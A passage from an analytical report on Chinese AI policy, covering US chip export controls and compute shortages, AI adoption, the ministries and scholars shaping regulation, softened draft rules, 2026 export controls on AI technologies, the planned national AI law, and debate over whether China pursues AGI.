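These counts are also old, and the country's research workforce was already growing quickly. China's share of presentations at the conference Ding used rose from 12.1 percent in 2010 to 20.5 percent in 2015. However, a white paper by Baidu and Zhejiang University found that many Chinese universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

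Electricity is one of China's strengths. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and reported subsidies lower the price further for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Cheap power lets Huawei make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's system.

But electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the estimated computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China's advantage in power may also shrink as chips become more efficient. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

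### Do export controls slow China down?

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections to other chips but almost the same processing power. The United States banned those a year later, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. It lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited imports.

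The same thing happened with a stronger chip, the H200. In January 2026 the United States began considering sales case by case, and it approved ten Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 600,000 H200s were then stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November without explaining why. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the chips stuck in Hong Kong equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for the year. China's chip shortage is therefore partly the result of its own policy.

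Renting computing power abroad had remained legal throughout. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule to stop companies getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Sellers also need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, the rule threatens China's largest single source of computing power.

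Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concluded that compute shortages were holding them back even before the rule. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much computing power as the entire Chinese industry.

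The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington allowed no chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If Washington approved the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip, for sale to China, the advantage would fall to less than four times. The second figure assumes that Chinese companies could buy the chips, which Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes doubtful.

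There is also good evidence that the controls speed up China's shift to domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies taking market share from Nvidia. Cao (2026) reports in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* that large Chinese companies are also turning to custom chips for particular tasks.

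Software for Chinese chips is catching up too, though from a low base. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times (Chen, 2026), reports that when the Chinese company SenseTime released a model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. The model's name, SenseNova Loop-9B, suggests it has only nine billion parameters, and running a small model is much easier than training a large one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

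The controls can slow China while encouraging it to switch to domestic chips, because they give Huawei customers it might not have won otherwise but leave the country with less computing power in total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that even if Huawei at least doubled its production every year, its computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. This estimate supports the claim that Chinese chips cannot soon replace American ones.

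It is harder to say how much of China's shift to domestic chips Washington caused. China was already funding national champions in chips before 2018, and it has since turned down American chips that it was allowed to buy. Beijing would probably have pushed for domestic chips anyway, but Chinese companies would have had less reason to put up with them.

The restrictions on manufacturing equipment may matter more in the long run than those on finished chips. Without the most advanced machines for printing circuits, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. The new rules could also disrupt Chinese chipmakers in the short term. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that the effect would depend on how strictly Washington enforces the rules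 and whether domestic manufacturers have enough capacity (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026).

### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Ding has since argued that most comparisons of this kind focus on the wrong thing. *China's AI Implementation Gap* treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and brings large benefits only after those industries reorganise around it. The paper argues that a country gains more from spreading such a technology widely than from inventing it. Ding's main historical example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. In his account, its economy grew faster than those of Britain and Germany because it adapted machine tools to almost every branch of manufacturing, not because it dominated new industries such as chemicals and electricity.

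By this standard, Ding thinks China is weaker than its models suggest. China ranked 83rd in a United Nations agency's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018, American companies' average cloud adoption rate was over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. The United States also produced more than twice as many AI papers co-written by university and company researchers as China did, and Ding sees such collaboration as a way to spread new methods.

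Much of this evidence concerns older technologies, and most of it predates ChatGPT. A company that was slow to buy cloud storage might still adopt a chatbot quickly, since its employees can use one on their phones. Ding acknowledges that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very fast, but he regards them as exceptions. He notes that the gap between inventing AI and using it is not unique to China. In a 2024 survey of six countries, not including China, just 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every day.

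Newer evidence on Ding's argument is mixed. The NDRC's 80 percent figure for AI in key industries is too vague to be strong evidence against it. Driverless taxis are better evidence, since they have spread to more Chinese cities than American ones, but Ding already considered consumer services of this kind a Chinese strength. CAICT's figures support his argument, as they still show cloud utilisation in China at less than half the American rate. This is close to the ratio Ding reported for 2018, though the two sources may not measure the same thing.

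Revenue is an unreliable measure of adoption, so the low revenue of Chinese AI companies supports Ding less than it seems to. Chinese developers often charge less than American ones, and a factory that downloads an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing. Demand for chips suggests heavier use than revenue does. Chinese companies want far more chips than they can get, and they need them to serve customers as well as to train models.

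On Ding's argument, the chip shortage matters more, because adoption needs computing power too. A company with too few chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its existing customers. Chinese chips are better suited to serving customers. Huawei built the Ascend 950PR for the stage when a finished model reads a user's request, and the chip makes up half of the company's estimated production for 2026. If Huawei can make enough of them, export controls might hold back China's frontier laboratories more than its factories and hospitals.

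## Who in China shapes AI policy, and where do their interests conflict?

Beijing has kept out American chips that its own AI companies wanted to buy, which is one sign that institutions within China want different things from AI. The Party leadership wants both fast growth and firm political control, and it has assigned most of the work on each goal to different ministries. Provinces, companies and scholars try to influence the details.

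### What each group wants

| Actor | Main interest in AI | Main means of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Growth, national power and Party rule | Sets the direction and can overrule any ministry |
| CAC | Control of online information | Registers and audits AI services, supervises TC260 |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Protection against spies and political unrest | Intelligence work and political policing |
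| NDRC | Economic growth through wider use of AI | Coordinates AI+ and co-signs regulations |
| MIIT | Stronger industry | Industrial plans, ethics rules, CAICT's research and testing |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research | Science projects, advisory committees, a share in export rules |
| Provinces and cities | Investment, and credit with Beijing | Subsidies, data centres, local trials |
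| Large companies | Rules they can afford to follow | Lobbying and technical knowledge |
| Start-ups | Money, chips and customers abroad | Successful models that leaders notice |
| Scholars and advisers | Varies from person to person | Draft laws, articles and private advice |

The balance of power among the ministries has changed several times. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe how the science ministry led in 2017, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had only a marginal role. The CAC became dominant after 2020 because algorithms were by then choosing news and entertainment for hundreds of millions of people, and personalised feeds could crowd out the stories that officials wanted at the top. Its early rules made companies register their algorithms, and its staff learned from this work what they could realistically ask of AI companies.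 Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

The NDRC then gained influence. Officials treat the order of signatures on a regulation as a sign of rank, and the NDRC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. A specialist interviewed by the China Media Project after the July 2024 plenum said that leaders no longer saw AI governance mainly as managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC, and now saw it as a question of national power.

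Provincial governments both promote and police AI companies. Liaoning, in the north-east, wants a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. In Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, the authorities reportedly screen investors before they can meet the company's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. Success can bring a start-up both state support and unwelcome restrictions. It doesn't always bring investment, since venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025.

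Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, is an influential adviser, though he has no power to issue rules. He chaired an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019, and he helped found the safety network described in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). That network is a coalition of existing institutions, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* suggests that the government chose this form to avoid picking a winner among them.

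Ordinary people have much less influence. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of public opposition to political control and warns against mistaking silence for consent. Companies can complain to officials in private, but workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have no independent organisation to speak for them.

### Four accounts of how policy gets made

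Sheehan compared the process to a funnel in his 2023 paper *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. A real-world problem attracts attention, and Party ideology influences which parts of it officials consider dangerous. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and company researchers debate what to do about it, and ministries turn some of their ideas into rules. Sheehan noted that these stages overlap and can occur in a different order.

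The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms fit this account. They responded to a real loss of control over the news, and they required platforms to spread "positive energy", a Party phrase too vague to enforce. They also led platforms to let users switch recommendations off. AI safety took a similar route. Senior academics with government ties began warning about catastrophic risks after 2022, and the July 2024 plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained linked to competition between countries. The funnel explains where a rule's ideas come from better than it explains why the rule is strict or lenient.

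Singer and Sheehan's later paper tries to explain the strictness. They argue that leaders tighten control when the economy is growing and Chinese technology looks strong, and loosen it when both look weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Economy | View of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Still catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
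| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Strong | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer AI rules |
| Since early 2025 | Weak | Strong, after DeepSeek-R1 | Unsettled |

Singer and Sheehan say that the economy and technological confidence moved together until 2025. Their own figures do not quite support this, because in the first period growth was healthy but China saw itself as behind, and policy was loose. If that period is a guide, confidence in Chinese technology matters more than growth, and control should have tightened again after DeepSeek's success. Control did tighten in some areas. New rules in 2025 required companies to label AI-generated content, and China's leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to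 the United States. However, four periods are very few to base a pattern on, and outsiders partly infer the leaders' confidence from the same policies it is supposed to explain.

In her 2024 book *High Wire*, Angela Huyue Zhang attributes swings in Chinese regulation to how agencies respond to the leadership. Regulators hesitate to act against an industry the leadership favours, so problems build up. When leaders finally show displeasure, agencies compete to prove their loyalty and go too far, and the economic damage forces the leadership to retreat. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 fits this pattern well. Regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry, and the state later eased off.

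AI rules have mostly swung less sharply, partly because regulators published drafts and corrected them before they took effect. Overreaction to signals from above may be easier to see in AI promotion, where some local officials built data centres without enough demand or copied AI+ schemes from one another.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, argues that the main tension in China is between "control", meaning the Party's command over information, and "speed", meaning the rapid adoption of AI. Americans, by contrast, argue about whether models are advancing faster than people can make them safe. Lee places the MSS and the CAC on the side of control, citing mainly a September 2026 essay by the security minister. The NDRC and MIIT favor speed, as do local officials who want to show results.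 A smaller group with ties to the science ministry and some laboratories worries about the most advanced models, but it has much less power.

Lee admits that the two sides overlap, since MIIT co-issued the labelling rules and the CAC supervises the committee behind China's AI safety framework. The overlap grew in 2026. MIIT led the ethics rules of April 2026, which require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they start. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed the exception. In November, the NDRC announced faster work on a national AI law. The division describes what each ministry usually does, but it doesn't reliably predict a ministry's position on a particular rule.

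### Two drafts that regulators softened

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that no developer could have fully followed. They would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, but language models learn from too much text for anyone to check line by line. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Singer and Sheehan report that large companies also lobbied quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released its Ernie Bot chatbot to a limited group of users in March. The final rules came out in July.

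In the second, more recent case, the CAC circulated draft rules in December 2025 on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning systems that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's newsletter compared the two versions article by article in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

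| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative AI, 2023** | | |
| Training data | Guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve them |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month limit |
| Systems not offered to the public in China | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
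| **AI companions, 2025–2026** | | |
| Scope | All human-like AI | Services offering continuous emotional interaction; tutoring and office tools exempt |
| User in danger, for example suicidal | A person must take over the conversation | Take necessary measures, including offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | One "minor mode" | Modes for different ages, parental consent for under-14s, no virtual partners or family members |

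Both sets of changes made the rules cheaper to follow. A company with millions of users would need a large staff on call to take over every dangerous conversation, and *AI Safety in China* had predicted that such requirements would be dropped. The CAC also renamed a chapter of the companion rules from "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation" and added childcare to the list of uses it encourages.

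The regulators gave way only in part. The 2023 rules still forbade content that goes against "core socialist values" and required a security assessment for services able to sway public opinion. In the companion rules, regulators tightened protections for children but eased most other duties. These changes don't fit any account in which control as a whole goes up or down. Regulators seem to have dropped duties that were hard to carry out and kept, or strengthened, the ones they cared about most.

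The 2023 case supports parts of several accounts. The CAC wrote a strict draft during an economic slump, five months after ChatGPT had shown how far behind China was. If the economy and confidence in Chinese technology determined policy directly, the draft should have been lenient from the start. The CAC's habits as a censor explain the draft better, while the slump helps explain why the critics succeeded. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, used the title of an analysis to make the critics' argument that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

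Singer and Sheehan suggest that the CAC may also have softened its approach because it decided that chatbots needed less control than it first thought. A chatbot that says something forbidden about Taiwan says it to one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. If that was the CAC's reasoning, lobbying made less difference than the timing suggests.

The ethics rules became slightly stricter between draft and final version, so two softened drafts do not show that drafts are usually softened. These rules also received far less attention abroad than the rules on chatbots.

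### Open-weight models and the export rules of 2026

Chinese companies had commercial reasons to give their best models away. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Wide use brings improvements and attention that a company short of chips would struggle to get on its own. Chinese customers are also less willing to pay for software, so a company gives up less revenue by publishing a model. Even paid access is cheap. In January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored the same on one index.

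The state also gained from open models, which help AI+ spread and reduce dependence on American suppliers. Singer and Sheehan point out that the provinces could not each afford to train a frontier model, but they can adapt a free one for local hospitals or factories. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or adopted it because it is short of chips.

For some engineers, openness is also a matter of principle. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September 2026 blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wants the best AI to be open, cheap and available to everyone. Liu fears that a few companies will keep it for themselves, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it.

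The security objection to open-weight models is that criminals and foreign armies can download them too, and that publishing them gives China's technical advances to competitors. These concerns had little visible effect on policy until 16 October 2026, when the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies. MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), says 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

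The draft export-control catalogue would ban exports of some technologies and require a licence for others. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists AI that writes and mutates malicious code as prohibited and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities as restricted. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministries would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve national defence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restricted list covers models with more than two trillion parameters.

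The parameter limit is a crude measure of danger because a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. It would not have covered even the largest Chinese models of 2025, which had about one trillion parameters. The separate entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities address hacking ability more directly. But any model that is good at programming can also find flaws in programs, and the ministry's answers to reporters do not make clear how it would classify such a model.

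What matters most for open-weight release is a set of exceptions:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology that is already open-source or published in a paper | Outside the controls |
| Foreign customers using a model through an app, website or API (a connection between programs) | Outside the controls |
| Publishing a restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
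| Installing a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The commerce ministry said companies with an automatic licence could in effect export as soon as they filed the paperwork. It also said it had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The exceptions look like the result of those talks, since they protect both ways in which Chinese developers reach foreign users.

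The public could comment until 15 November, but a registration rule applied immediately. Until the final list takes effect, any company exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register the recipient, country, purpose and expected value with the commerce ministry. Licensing a technology for use abroad counts as an export, and so does a change of ownership that puts it under foreign control.

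Companies adapted quickly. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

In the short term, the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models. But a company that once made that decision alone would now need permission to publish its largest models, and the government could stop granting permission automatically. The ministry would also learn in advance who plans to send which technology where.

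Foreign and official accounts give different motives for the draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of China's contest with Washington, while the commerce ministry called it a routine revision aimed at no particular country and spoke of keeping AI under human control. The list suggests more than one motive. The entry on malicious code fits a concern about misuse, but the restrictions on chip design and solar panel production have more to do with protecting an industrial lead.

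The timing fits Singer and Sheehan's idea that China tightens control when it feels technologically strong, because a country has little reason to restrict exports of technology that nobody wants. But six months earlier, the CAC had softened the companion rules. China was loosening regulation of AI companies at home while tightening control over what they send abroad, so its policy can't be placed on a single scale from loose to tight.

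### The national AI law

China has no general law on AI, although the government announced plans for one in 2023. It relies on narrower rules for algorithms, generative AI, content labelling and AI companions, which agencies can write and change faster than the legislature can pass a law.

Three groups of legal scholars have published their own draft AI laws. The first two drafts, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, are each about 30 pages long and are meant to regulate AI as a whole. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University instead proposed a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector to go with it.

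Though short, the Nanjing draft would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance, the manipulation of minors and serious violations of dignity. It would classify the use of AI in hiring, lending, medicine, court decisions and critical infrastructure as high-risk, and give rights to people affected by AI. Several articles would also limit the state's own use of AI. Those articles are probably the least likely to survive in an official bill, because the AI+ opinions call for more AI in public security and the control of online information.

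Official signals about the law changed within the year. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a single law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that an NDRC official said at a press conference on 3 November that China would speed up the legislation. The headline describes the law as both "basic" (基础性) and "comprehensive" (综合性), so it is unclear from the wording whether the government prefers the short or the long model. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but the AI item that Xinhua reported was the treaty founding WAICO.

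Agencies have their own reasons to care how detailed the law is. A detailed law could settle which of them leads on AI, while a short one would let each keep writing rules for its own field. The NDRC's role in the announcement may mean that economic planners want a say in this decision, but it doesn't show that they will write the law.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

On 6 November 2026 the same committee removed Li Lecheng as head of MIIT, one of the most important ministries for AI policy. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported the removal in one sentence and gave no reason. Even researchers who study MIIT's plans closely cannot tell from the announcement whether the cause was a corruption case, a policy dispute or something else.

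Researchers can study the ministries by comparing drafts, counting signatures and interviewing the scholars and companies that asked for changes. Those interviewees can describe what they asked for, but few know why officials agreed. The commerce ministry did not name the companies it consulted on the export rules or publish their objections.

Xi Jinping explicitly mentioned loss of control in his remarks at WAIC in July 2026, but DigiChina's forum found it unclear whether China's leaders share the concerns of foreign safety researchers. The speech shows that the leadership approved the phrase, but the discussion that led to it remains secret.

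This secrecy also makes it hard to rule out competing accounts of Chinese policy-making. For example, the CAC may have softened the companion rules because companies lobbied, because the NDRC worried about growth, or because the CAC's own staff found the draft unworkable. The published text is consistent with all three explanations. Minutes of the meetings between the five agencies could show which is correct, but China does not publish such records.

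## Is China trying to build artificial general intelligence?

Several Chinese companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. Researchers disagree about whether the Party-state shares that aim, but so far it has not acted as if AGI were close or would settle its rivalry with the United States. Debates about China and AGI often treat the companies' aims and the state's as the same. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab advises anyone who asks the question to say first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Her opening example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, which uses the term just as a business buzzword.

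English-language writers usually ask whether China is "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, defines this as believing that AI will likely outperform people in essentially every intellectual field within years, not decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment. By that definition, a laboratory can pursue AGI as a distant goal, or a government can mention it in a plan, without being AGI-pilled.

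### The sceptics' case

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that China's leadership had not made AGI a national target, and they saw no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project.

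ChinaTalk's article presents a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially about the government. Much of that case concerns funding. China's AI "megaproject" after 2017 cost about $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects. MIIT later made AGI a focus of a funding round that also covered the metaverse, but the projects it described would have data centres with 1,024 AI chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

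Many Chinese business leaders also talk about AI in more practical terms. Brookings describes an industry that competes on efficiency, adoption and physical products, with DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should use AI to solve development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

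Parts of this argument are out of date. In 2026, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories were not focused on the frontier, citing Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. But strong models are only weak evidence that a laboratory is pursuing AGI, because a company also needs a strong model to sell coding agents. The laboratory leaders' statements and spending, and the government's choice of words, are better evidence.

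### AGI in official texts

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Matthew Johnson, Jamestown Foundation, 2025) makes the fullest argument that the state itself wants AGI. Johnson reads Party and government texts since 2017 as moving steadily from an implicit AGI goal to an explicit one. He also argues that frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy support each other, so official enthusiasm for AI in factories is no evidence against an AGI goal. That last point is sound, but the documents he cites are less convincing, and the wording of each one matters.

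| Text | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" |
| Same plan | 强泛化能力 | "strong generalization capabilities" |
| Xi to the Politburo, 2018 | 勇闯人工智能科技前沿的“无人区” | "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI’s frontiers" |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | "exploring new paths toward AGI" |
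| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | 占领先机、赢得优势 | "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" |
| MIIT meeting, June 2025 | 统筹布局通用大模型和行业专用大模型 | "coordinate the layout of general large models and industry-specific large models" |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

In the first phrase from 2017, 通用 ("general") could describe the mathematical models, in which case the State Council was asking for general models of AI. Johnson is inconsistent about the phrase, quoting it as proof that AGI was an early target but later writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. The second phrase is even weaker evidence of an AGI goal, because 泛化 in machine learning means performing well on data that a system did not see in training, which a face-recognition program also has to do.

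Xi did not mention AGI when he urged scientists into uncharted zones in 2018, and a leader who wanted better chips or medical imaging could have used the same words. His 2025 phrase is competitive, but the word "decisive" was added in translation. The Chinese term, 先机, means an early opening or the initiative, and Johnson elsewhere translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand".

The MIIT meeting discussed 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, which Alibaba and DeepSeek already sell, but Johnson concludes from it that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". He also treats the AI+ opinions as a commitment to AGI, although the term does not appear in them. Sheehan's reading, which Afra quotes in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, fits the text better. He says the opinions pay little attention to frontier development and concentrate on using AI at roughly today's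 level to serve the Party's economic, social and political goals.

China's top leadership first used the term 通用人工智能 in spring 2023, when the Politburo stressed its development a few months after ChatGPT came out. An article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, then distinguished specialised from general-purpose AI and said that the general kind was still in its "early stages". ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that Chinese state media often clarify major announcements in this way. Here the clarification suggests that the term means systems that can do many tasks, and it doesn't mention outthinking people. The Believer's best reply is a People's Daily article from February 2025 in which Gao Wen described a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". Gao has briefed Xi on AI, so leaders have at least heard the stronger idea.

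The Five-Year Plan's sentence on 通用人工智能 is the best evidence that the state is aiming for AGI. Right after it, the planners call for progress on 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), and Qian argues that anyone who uses the two terms side by side must mean different things by them. This makes the older reading of 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" harder to defend for this plan than for the 2017 one. That reading is still possible, because planners could distinguish today's products from a broader future ability without expecting that ability to match a human's.

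Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It takes the verb "explore" to mean that Beijing either is not convinced that making current models bigger is the only route to AGI or does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. A commenter replies that five-year plans matter because officials' promotions usually depend on them. But none of this plan's headline indicators measures AI, so few officials' promotions are likely to depend on whether they explore AGI.

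### City programmes and state laboratories

Beijing's city government used almost the same phrase in 2023, three years before the Five-Year Plan. In its measures that year, the city proposed to look for AGI through embodied systems and "brain-inspired" ones, which borrow from how the human brain works. It also promised shared computing power, open training data and platforms for testing general intelligence. In 2020 the city had helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with backing from the science and education ministries. Its director, Zhu Songchun, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person.

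Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025 and divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Other places used the term more loosely. Inner Mongolia held a contest for applications of general AI that drew more than 120 companies. A similar contest in Anhui drew over 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies for settling in the province. Johnson counts these contests as steps towards AGI, but they look more like a common way for provinces to attract business. Even Beijing's measures list medicine, finance, government services and driverless cars as uses.

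American analysts at CSET take the local work more seriously. *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers who want to connect AI to real activity across a whole city. They expect AGI to emerge from this experience, which would be free of the web's disinformation, and they expect the system to improve with each use. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, lists misconceptions about China's "quest" for AGI, starting with one about the Chinese term for AGI.

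Brain-inspired computing has few customers today, so a city that pays for it probably wants new kinds of intelligence as well as new companies. That makes it hard to say that no part of the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. But the known programmes are scattered, and BIGAI did not build any of the leading Chinese models of 2026.

### Alibaba and superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses people and keeps improving itself, in a speech at the company's September 2025 conference. He called AGI a certainty (AGI已是确定性事件) and only a beginning. In the first stage he described, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, it acts on people's behalf by using tools and writing code. In the last, it takes in raw data from the physical world, redesigns its own training and improves with every cycle.

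Wu had an obvious commercial reason to say this. He presented AI as the electricity of a new era and Alibaba as one of the few companies that could supply it. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that he expected only five or six global cloud platforms to survive. Months earlier, he had described AGI as able to do more than 80 percent of what people can do, and argued that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, found Wu sincere but thought investors' enthusiasm for AI spending better explained the speech.

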